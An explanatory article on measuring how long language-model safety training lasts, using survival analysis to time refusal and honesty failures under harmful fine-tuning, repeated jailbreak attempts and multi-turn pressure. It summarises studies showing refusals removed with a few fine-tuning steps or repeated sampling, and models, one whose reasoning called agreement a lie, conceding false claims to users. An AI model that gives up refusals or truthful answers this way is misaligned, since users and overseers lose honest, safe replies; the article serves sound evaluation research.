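# Measuring how long safety training lasts under fine-tuning, drift and adversarial pressure

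## What it means for safety training to last

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that makes it refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the first and longest phase of its training teaches it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This does not by itself make the model helpful, truthful or harmless, so developers train it further, commonly on written examples of good replies (instruction tuning) and on people's judgements of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

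A refusal is a reply that declines to help, as when a user asks how to break into a house and the model answers that it cannot assist. Honesty is harder to define, but researchers can test one part of it by checking whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user objects without evidence.

Both behaviours are tendencies that training has put into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Later events can weaken these tendencies. How long safety training lasts means how much further training, how many hostile attempts or how long a conversation a model withstands before the behaviour fails.

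### Three pressures

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually a small set for one job, such as tutoring school pupils. It adjusts the weights to make the new replies more probable, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect the model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, and the model became responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on common instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. This milder effect is the greater concern for most users, because they don't want to remove refusals and may not think to check them.

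Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for the speed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They also compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them.

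They also ran the test in reverse. The Llama base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its reply with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model has already learned from ordinary language to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can produce most of its visible effect by changing only the opening words. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes those opening tokens most. With 100 examples, six training steps raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. These measurements come from models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the same paper describes a training method that extends the effect deeper into the reply. The shallowness therefore comes from how developers trained those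 models, and other safety-trained models need not share it.

A model can also fail without any change to its weights when it is used in conditions unlike those of its safety training, such as another language, a much longer conversation, or work as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). These conditions do not always make a model less safe. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six languages besides English and found that harmful compliance did not consistently rise in the languages with less available text.

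Safety training also has to withstand people who keep trying to get a harmful answer. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. Even repeating the same prompt can help an attacker, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random and may reply differently the next time. Most tests look only at the replies a model happened to produce. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that these tests don't show how probable other replies to the same prompt were.

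### Why one final score tells so little

Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak test by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful reply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with the wording unchanged and the randomness at its default setting. An automated judge found at least one harmful reply for half the requests, and so counted them as broken. A cruder check, which only looks for stock phrases of refusal, counted all 50 as broken. The score therefore depends on the judge and the number of attempts, and it doesn't show which attempt first produced a harmful reply to each request.

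Suppose two models each face 100 harmful requests, with up to 100 attempts at each, and each model eventually complies with 50 of them. Model A always complies on the second attempt, and model B on the ninetieth. Both have an attack success rate of 50%, but a tester who stopped after ten attempts would have reported 50% for A and 0% for B. *Fair ASR* (2026) recommends plotting the success rate at every budget of attempts, along with the average number of calls made to the model, where a request that never succeeds counts as the full budget. That average is 51 calls for A and 95 for B.

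The number of calls an attack needs matters to whoever runs the model, because each extra call gives monitoring another chance to notice the attacker and step in. Menon and Cheng (2026) observe in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that the ordinary success rate gives equal credit to an immediate success and to one after hundreds of calls. Their alternative score deducts a penalty for extra calls, but with the penalty they chose, a success on the last permitted call still scores at least 0.8 out of 1, so the score still obscures much of the timing. Tests of honesty have the same problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) note in *Time-to-Inconsistency* that static scores cannot distinguish a model that gives way at once under mild pressure from one that holds for many turns first.

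Some developers now publish both the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures. Outside biology and chemistry, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still draw a harmful response in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, fewer than half the scenarios produced one. A reader who saw only the per-attempt figure would have thought the model much safer against a persistent attacker than it was.

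Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe a trial of lung cancer patients after surgery in which 81.4% of those who received radiotherapy alone relapsed, against 69.2% of those who also had chemotherapy. They call these percentages potentially misleading because the figures don't reflect how long each patient stayed well. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments.

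### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Here, that event is the failure event, the observed outcome that a tester counts as the end of safe behaviour, such as the first harmful reply. Time can be measured in attempts, conversation turns, training steps, hours or any other quantity that only increases, and the chosen quantity is called the clock.

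Let T be the time at which a unit fails. A unit is whatever the tester follows, such as one harmful request put to one model. The survival function S(t) is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t, or Pr(T > t). It starts at 1 and never increases. The attack success rate after t attempts is 1 − S(t), so it describes the curve at only one point.

The hazard h(t) is the risk of failing at time t among units that have not yet failed. When time is counted in whole steps, it is the conditional probability Pr(T = t given T ≥ t), where T is the time of failure. If a test starts with 1,000 requests and 200 break at the first attempt, h(1) is 20%. If 80 of the remaining 800 break at the second, h(2) is 10%, because the 200 already broken no longer count. If 36 of the remaining 720 break at the third, h(3) is 5%.

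To survive t attempts, a request has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. Each of those steps has probability 1 − h(u), and multiplying them gives the link between the two quantities:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In the example, S(3) = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684, which matches the 684 of 1,000 requests that remain unbroken. Knowing either the survival function or the hazard at every step is enough to calculate the other. When time is continuous, the hazard is a rate per unit of time, and the product becomes S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated from 0 to t.

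A failure time is censored when testers know only that it falls after a certain time, before it, or between two times. When a test ends before every unit has failed, the remaining failure times are right-censored. For example, a request that still draws a refusal at attempt 100, when the budget runs out, would fail only after attempt 100, if ever. If a tester first examines a model after 50 steps of fine-tuning and finds the refusals already gone, the failure time is left-censored at 50. If refusals hold at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) at step 100 and fail at step 200, the failure time is interval-censored between the two.

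Leaving out censored units, or counting them as failures at the time the test stopped, distorts the estimate. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, warn that excluding or ignoring censored observations can lead to biased predictions. In the example of the two models, averaging only the broken requests would give model A a typical life of two attempts, even though half its requests had not broken when the test ended.

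### Constant, rising and falling hazards

The shape of the hazard over time determines what a past record implies about the future.

Under a constant hazard, the risk at the next step is the same however long the unit has lasted. For example, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age. A car tyre has a rising hazard, since wear makes each further thousand kilometres riskier than the last. Clark and colleagues illustrate a falling hazard with patients recovering from surgery, whose risk is highest early on and falls with each day they survive.

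If the hazard were constant, a model that had resisted 500 attempts to make it comply with a request would be as likely to comply on the next attempt as it was on the first. If the hazard rose, the effect of repeated attempts would accumulate, and the model's past resistance would make it seem safer than it is. If the hazard fell, most failures would come early, and past resistance would be good evidence that the model will resist later attempts.

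The number of failures at each step is a poor guide to the shape of the hazard, because it also depends on how many requests are left. If 1,000 requests face a constant hazard of 5%, about 50 break at the first attempt but only about 26 at the fourteenth, when barely half are left.

A single number describes a constant hazard. If the risk per attempt is p, then S(t) = (1 − p)^t, and the half-life, the time by which half the units have failed, solves (1 − p)^t = 0.5. That gives t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). For p = 5% the half-life is 0.693 / 0.0513, or about 13.5 attempts, so 51% of requests survive 13 attempts and 49% survive 14. After 27 attempts a quarter remain. A constant hazard is the only kind whose half-life is the same from every starting point.

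*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, draws the cumulative curves for risks of 1%, 3% and 5% per attempt. The formula gives these values:

| Risk per attempt | Half-life (attempts) | Broken after 10 attempts | Broken after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.0 | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 22.8 | 26.3% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A model that fails once in a hundred tries looks safe in a single-attempt test, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries each request a hundred times will succeed at least once on most of them. The survey's curves, which it presents as mathematical illustrations, assume this independence. In practice, near-copies of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts.

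In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the 50 requests broke within 100 attempts. How many more would break in another 100 depends on the assumption about risk. If every request carried the same constant risk, that risk would be about 0.7% per attempt, and another 100 attempts would break half of the remainder. But the result would also be 50% if 25 requests were easy to break and the other 25 impossible, in which case another 100 attempts would break no more.

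### Survival analysis reaches language models

Researchers brought these tools to language models in 2025, at first to study capability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at long tasks with a constant hazard for each minute the task would take a human, which gives each agent its own half-life. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses found falling hazards and Ord gave up the constant-hazard model, but data pooled across tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task or the tasks merely differ in difficulty.

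Work on safety followed in June 2025, when Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, considered when the first failure will occur, counted in replies to a single prompt, rather than how probable a failure is. They treated the limited number of replies as censoring, which matters when an unsafe reply may turn up once in a million tries and the tester can sample only ten. If the replies are independent, their measure reduces to the constant-hazard case, but it stays well defined when an attacker changes the prompt between attempts. In October, Li and colleagues measured time in conversation turns and counted the abandonment of a correct answer as the failure. In February 2026, Talokar and colleagues measured time by the number of attack strategies tried against an agent. None of the three studies measured time in training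 steps.

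## Choosing the clock, the unit and the failure event

Before testers can draw a survival curve, they have to choose a clock, a unit and a failure event. Different choices can change the same model's measured half-life, and can make a constant hazard look as if it is rising or falling.

### Which clock answers which question

| Clock | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | How many updates to the weights does the behaviour withstand? | The effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size |
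| Training tokens | How much text does it withstand? | The count depends on how each model splits text into tokens |
| Distinct examples | How much data must someone collect to remove it? | The clock stops when training repeats the data |
| Cumulative learning rate | How much learning does it withstand, whatever the schedule? | The sum ignores what the data teach |
| KL divergence from the original model | How far can the model's output shift before safety fails? | It is a result of training, and it can fall as well as rise |
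| Attempts | How many tries does an attacker need? | Some attempts are better than others |
| Conversation turns | How long does the behaviour last within one conversation? | Users differ in how hard they push |
| Expert hours | How much skilled work does a failure cost? | The answer depends on who the experts are |
| Calendar time | How long after release does the protection last? | Attackers, methods and the model itself all change meanwhile |

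An optimizer step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps, with eight examples per step from a set of 9,000. The model had seen the whole set by step 1,125. After that, the number of examples processed kept rising, but the number of distinct examples stayed at 9,000. A clock that counts distinct examples therefore could not order any failures in the last two thirds of the run.

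Step counts are also hard to compare between studies. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which work on defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Different data and learning rates can produce such gaps even when the counts are correct.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can serve as a clock that puts different training runs on one scale. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on mathematics or general instructions, varying the learning rate and updating either all the weights or a small added set. Safety scores fell as the divergence per token from the starting model grew. In a set of 48 fine-tuning settings, most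 ended between 0.02 and 0.3, and beyond about 0.3 the models' helpfulness collapsed too. The larger models kept more of their safety at a given divergence, so the same divergence does not mean the same loss of safety in different models. The measured divergence also depends on the prompts used, since a model could change greatly on harmful requests and hardly at all on average over ordinary ones.

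KL divergence is useful for studying how safety fades, but it is a poor measure of what an attacker spends on data, computing and labour to cause a failure. Attempts and expert hours reflect that cost more closely. A developer deciding how often to retest a model after routine updates would do better to count steps or tokens.

### How a clock can create a hazard shape

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Many training runs raise the rate from zero to its peak during a warmup, then lower it. Zloczower and colleagues used a warmup of 337 steps, followed by a cosine decay, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave.

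In a linear warmup that starts at zero, step k uses (k − 1)/337 of the peak rate. Adding up the first 337 steps gives

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 336) / 337 = 168.

By step 337 the model has therefore received only 168 steps' worth of training at the peak rate. Suppose each step's worth of training at the peak rate carries a constant 1% risk of failure. The hazard per step is then about 0.1% at step 34, 0.5% at step 169 and 1% at step 338. A tester who counts steps would find a tenfold rise and might conclude that damage accumulates, although the risk per unit of learning never changed.

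The decay has the opposite effect. If the cosine schedule reaches zero at the end of the run, the learning rate at step 3,000 is about 4% of its peak, and the hazard per step has fallen to about 0.04%. Models that last this long would look resistant only because they have almost stopped learning.

Plotting failures against the running sum of the learning rate removes most of this distortion. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses that sum as its "intrinsic time" to analyze training mathematically. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) compares training runs at equal sums and finds that their losses still differ, by an amount that tracks the difference in their learning rates. Both papers study prediction error rather than refusals, so the sum is a reasonable but untested correction for safety tests. It is safest to report both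 clocks and the learning rate schedule.

Switching to a different clock doesn't reveal what a shorter schedule would have done. As Zloczower and colleagues point out, their early checkpoints fall inside a warmup designed for the full run, so these checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need.

Calendar time can also mislead when risk changes with time since entry into the study. In a German study of 29,607 older patients with fractures, Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026, *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*) compared patients treated before and after their hospitals gained a quality certificate. On a calendar clock, certification appeared to raise the hazard of death by a statistically significant 13%. On a clock that started at each patient's admission, the increase was 4% and not significant. The risk of death is highest just after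 admission and then falls, and on any given date, patients from before certification had usually been in the study longer, so their risk had already dropped. When the researchers matched patients by admission date, the difference disappeared (hazard ratio 0.99).

If attackers find most weaknesses soon after release, comparing two language models released three months apart by calendar date would make the newer one look worse. Counting time from each model's release fixes this, but it doesn't account for improvements in attack methods that affect both. *Modelling multiple time-scales with flexible parametric survival models* describes regression models that include several clocks at once. Companies also often update or withdraw commercial models without notice, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives as a reason for avoiding these models altogether. A tester who follows one over calendar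 time may therefore be timing the failure of a different model from the one they started with.

### What counts as one unit

The unit can be a prompt, a conversation, a training run or a model. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (2026), Topol followed 60 harmful prompts on each of three models, repeating each prompt unchanged up to ten times. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues followed conversations in which a second language model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. In harmful fine-tuning, the natural unit is the training run, because each run changes one set of weights.

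Zloczower and colleagues tested each run on the same 1,000 prompts at 21 checkpoints. The resulting 21,000 scores measure that run precisely but give almost no information about how another run of the same recipe would turn out, because they all come from one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). At each checkpoint, all 1,000 prompts are tested on the same weights, so if chance makes the model unusually fragile, many of them will fail early together.

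A formula makes this concrete. Suppose a tester trains R runs and puts n fresh prompts to each. If B is the variance between runs and W the variance among prompts within a run, the average failure rate has a variance of

B / R + W / (R × n).

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points (B = 0.0009) and W is 0.16, testing one run with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 3.0. Testing ten runs with 100 prompts each requires the same number of replies as the first design and lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

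Differences of this size occur. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated fine-tuning five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the runs. The replies were generated without randomness, so the spread came from the training.

Chance in pretraining matters too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 models of 1 billion parameters from 25 sets of pretraining data. Each set had three pretraining runs, and each run received the same safety training with two seeds. They measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past each model's refusals, then correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run. It fell to 0.811 for models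 from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for models pretrained on different data.

The rate at which models broke followed a different pattern. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in that rate to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed, though these estimates are very uncertain (the interval for data runs from 12% to 70%). A ranking of prompts by survival time on one model may therefore not carry over to a sister model, even if their overall failure rates are similar. These models are very small, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of commercial ones.

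The right unit depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether one finished model is ready for release can treat prompts as its units, because it will release only that model. Someone who claims that a training method makes safety last longer needs several runs of the method, and should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs rather than single prompts. Runs with different learning rates don't count as repeats, since each rate is a separate condition.

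### When a refusal has failed

For a single prompt, the usual failure event is the first harmful reply, but "harmful" still has to be defined. Topol sorted replies into five levels (incoherent text, full refusal, general background, specific steps towards the harmful goal, and direct compliance) and counted only the last two as failures. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would have included incoherent text and general background too.

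That difference can be large. In the repeated-prompt experiment from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the share of requests counted as broken was 100% by the check for refusal phrases, 50% by the automated judge and about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. Changing the evaluation procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of the paper's ranking to the bottom.

The definition should also state the number of replies per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a test with one reply per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, because replies to the same prompt vary.

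For a training run, testers often need a threshold, such as the first checkpoint at which the model refuses fewer than 80% of harmful prompts. Thresholds are unreliable when the prompt set is small. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings whose refusal rates after harmful fine-tuning differed by 20 percentage points, or two replies out of ten. A measured rate of 50% on ten prompts is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

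Repeated testing makes this worse, because the first low result stops the clock. Take a model that steadily refuses 90% of harmful prompts. On ten prompts, it has a 7% chance of refusing seven or fewer and so seeming to fall below 80%. Over 21 checkpoints with independent replies, the chance of at least one such false failure is 78%. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, that chance is practically zero. Testers can also require a second low result before they record a failure. They need to decide in advance what to do if refusals later return.

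Some studies, including one by Zloczower and colleagues, report only an average harmfulness score. An average of 0.3 could mean that three replies in ten were fully harmful or that every reply was slightly harmful. A failure time can be defined only once someone picks a threshold for the average, and anyone who picks one after the study should show how the result changes with other thresholds.

Capability also matters because a model damaged by training may comply with harmful requests but produce nonsense. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the score on a general knowledge test drops by no more than 10%.

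### When honesty has failed

A model may make a false statement because it learned something wrong, so counting its errors as lies would measure knowledge instead of honesty.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first asks a factual question neutrally, with related questions to check that the answer is stable, and treats this answer as the model's belief. A second prompt gives the model a reason to lie. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing the statement under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that gives the same wrong date both times is inaccurate but honest, while one that gives the right date when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure is dishonest. In a study of fine-tuning, testers should repeat the neutral question at every checkpoint, because training may have changed the belief itself.

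Concealment needs its own failure event. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes cases in MASK where the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to give the user a false account. The tester needs no neutral question in these cases, because the facts are in the instructions. Silence is harder to score than a false account. One way to score it is to ask a question that cannot be answered honestly without the fact, and record whether the fact appears in the reply.

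Abandoning a correct answer under pressure is the failure event that best fits a turn clock. Tang and colleagues define it strictly, counting a conversation as failed only when the model asserts the user's false claim in its own voice, without conditions. A reply that mostly agrees with the user and buries the correct answer does not count as a failure, although a separate measure records whether the correction is still there. This definition produces fewer false alarms than a looser one but records failures later.

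On some questions, a model never gives the correct answer, even at the start. Tang and colleagues count these cases as failures at turn 1 and also report them separately. Olmo3-7b-Instruct, a small open model, had 37 such cases among 100 questions with a false premise. Its failure rate was 57% by turn 5 and 90% by turn 25. Without the 37, the rates are 32% (20 of 63) and 84% (53 of 63). The early part of the curve changes most, so counting ignorance as failure can make a hazard appear to start high and then fall. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly before any pressure, which is better for timing the loss of honesty.

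Even then, a changed answer may not be a response to pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the neutral question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a false assertion from the user changed 15–34%. A control group of conversations without pressure shows how much change comes from asking again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes this comparison by replaying the same earlier answer with and without a line of pressure, so that nothing else differs.

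A model may also change its answer because the user's arguments persuaded it. Tang and colleagues looked for the correct position in the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. It was still present in 50–89% of the failures they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro conceded at turn 12 even though it had described agreement as a lie in its written reasoning. Such cases are much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a changed answer alone. But written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its reply, so if the correct position is missing from it, that would not prove that the model had changed its belief.

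### How judge errors accumulate

Large tests rely on a judge, usually another language model, to classify replies. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, the error is small in a test with one attempt per prompt. But if testers make up to 100 attempts per prompt and stop at the first flag, about 63% of the prompts that never truly fail will appear to have failed (1 − 0.99^100).

This calculation assumes that each error is independent. If the judge misreads every reply to the same 1% of prompts, only 1% of prompts will appear to fail, however many attempts there are. Real judges probably lie between these extremes, so testers need to check repeated replies to the same prompts as well as a random sample of all replies.

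Independent false flags also change the shape of the curve. They add a constant hazard of about 1% per attempt, so a true hazard that falls to zero will seem to level off at about 1%. Missed failures, by contrast, make a prompt seem to last longer than it did.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies to harmful requests, and found that the judges did little better than chance. The attack that relied on drawing very many replies had the highest apparent success rate on one small model, but the lowest after correction for false flags. But the sample was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The result shows that a flag is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't give the rate of false flags across all replies.

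*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling succeeded on many more prompts than sampling a single reply, even after correcting for false flags.

### Correcting for judge error

The simplest remedy is to judge each reply several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a failure only if every verdict agrees. If a judge's errors were independent, requiring three matching verdicts would cut a 1% false-flag rate to one in a million. But this rule also misses more failures. Under the same assumption, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies on each verdict would catch only 73% of them. Repetition doesn't correct a misreading that the judge makes consistently, and neither does a panel of different judges if they share it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

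Human review of first failures deals with both kinds of false flag. A person reads each flagged reply, and if it is harmless, the attempts on that prompt resume. If 1,000 prompts never fail and each gets 100 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies leaves about 1,000 of the 100,000 for a person to read. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged replies to find failures the judge missed.

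Where people cannot read every flag, testers can estimate the judge's error rates from a labelled sample and correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen formula, which for a failure rate is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

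For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the correction lowers a flagged rate of 5% to 4.5% and a flagged rate of 1.5% to 0.6%, so it matters most when failures are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Reusing one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases, but this overall rate is not enough to apply the correction, which requires separate counts of false flags and misses.

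The uncertainty in the judge's error rates has to carry through to the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, does this by resampling whole papers, redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times. A safety test could resample whole training runs in the same way. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, from a small set with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's labels.

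These methods correct a single percentage. For failure times, the error rates can go into the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Wang, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, did this for Alzheimer's disease, where doctors examine patients repeatedly and stop at the first diagnosis, which may be wrong. Let f(k) be the probability that the true failure comes at time k, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The probability of a first flag at time t is then

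S(t) × sp^(t−1) × (1 − sp) + Σ f(k) × sp^(k−1) × (1 − se)^(t−k) × se,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to t. The first part covers units that have not failed, which the judge passed correctly t − 1 times and then flagged by mistake. The sum covers units that failed at time k, which the judge missed until time t.

This formula assumes that a failed unit stays failed. The assumption holds for Alzheimer's disease and may roughly hold for a model that has stopped refusing because of fine-tuning. It fails for repeated attempts at one prompt, where a harmful reply at attempt 3 does not make the reply at attempt 4 harmful. If each reply is independently harmful with probability r, the hazard of a flag is se × r + (1 − sp) × (1 − r), and the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers r at each attempt.

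Stopping at the first flag makes the error rates hard to estimate. *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes* (2015) suggests also giving a subset of units a perfect test. In a jailbreak test, that would mean having people label every reply to some of the prompts, including replies collected after the first flag. Where no labels exist, Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a grid of plausible error rates. In their data, ignoring the errors made the confidence intervals much too narrow.

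## Estimating survival when some runs end without a failure

Most tests of a language model end with some failure times unknown. A run may use up its budget without a failure, fail between two checkpoints, or fail before the first check. Handling these cases wrongly can make a model look much weaker or stronger than it is.

### How failure times go missing

Right censoring is the most common case, because every test has a limited budget. Talokar and colleagues gave each agent 176 harmful prompts and tried up to ten attack strategies per prompt. If none worked, they recorded the prompt as right-censored at ten.

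Interval censoring arises whenever testers examine a model at checkpoints. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints, each about one and a half times as far into training as the one before. The early gaps are a few steps wide, but the last gap spans steps 2,292 to 3,375. A model that passes at step 2,292 and fails at step 3,375 could have failed anywhere in those 1,083 steps, almost a third of the whole run.

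The same study contains a case of left censoring. Its warmup gave the first update a learning rate of zero, so the checkpoint at step 1 is the released model. Two versions of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, were already more harmful at that step than the other versions. If the failure threshold were below their starting scores, both would fail the first test, before fine-tuning had changed anything. It is best to report the number of such models separately and include only the rest in the survival curve.

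Left truncation is harder to notice because the missing models never enter the data. Suppose a company studies models that its customers have already fine-tuned for 500 steps, and keeps only those that still refuse harmful requests. Models that stopped refusing before step 500 are absent. If the company treats the remaining models as if it had observed them from step 0, it will estimate that no models fail in the first 500 steps.

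*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes a study which found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful peers. But winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference. The correction is to count a unit as at risk only once observation begins, so a model first seen at step 500 contributes nothing to the estimate for earlier steps. If every model entered at step 500, the data can show only how long models last after that point, given that they reached it.

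Selection at time zero needs no such correction, but it limits what a result covers. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings of four of their six defences partly for low harmfulness before the attack, so their results for those four cover only settings that had already been screened this way.

### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to draw a survival curve from right-censored data. Each time a failure occurs, it multiplies the survival estimate so far by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of units still under observation. A censored unit counts in n until it leaves the test.

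In a constructed example of ten fine-tuning runs, the tester checks refusals every ten steps, often enough to treat the failure times as exact. Five runs fail, at steps 40, 70, 70, 120 and 200. Machine faults end two others at steps 90 and 150, while the model still refuses, and three reach the budget of 300 steps without failing.

| Step | Runs at risk | Failures | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
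| 40 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 70 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.700 |
| 120 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.583 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.438 |

Seven runs remain after step 70, but only six are at risk at step 120, because a machine fault removed one at step 90. The median survival time is the first time at which S(t) falls to 0.5 or below, which here is step 200. Using only the five failed runs would give a median of 70, and counting every stopped run as a failure at its last step would give 135.

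Larger samples don't remove the error caused by dropping censored cases. Alligon and colleagues simulated 1,000 failure times with a true median of 25 and censored about 31% of them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median was 25.09, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.06.

Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the estimate:

SE = S(t) × √(Σ d / (n × (n − d))),

where the sum runs over the failure times up to t. At step 200 the sum is 1/90 + 2/63 + 1/30 + 1/12 = 0.160, so the standard error is 0.438 × 0.399 = 0.175. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.78. With ten runs, the data are compatible with almost any survival probability at step 200 except the extremes.

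The plain interval can also include impossible values, such as its upper limit of 1.09 at step 40. Calculating the interval on the scale of log(−log S) and converting back avoids this, and gives 0.12 to 0.73 at step 200. A third method, which uses log S, gives 0.20 to 0.96 at that step. *Simple imputation method for meta-analysis of survival rates* notes that statistical packages differ in their default method, so testers should name the one they used. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* reports that Greenwood's formula underestimates the true variance in small samples, so all three intervals are probably too narrow when the sample is small.

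Each of these intervals applies to a single time point. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* describes a simulation with 200 units in which the 95% intervals contained the true curve along its whole plotted length in only 38.8% of repetitions. A claim about the whole curve needs a simultaneous confidence band, which is wider.

### Failures between checkpoints

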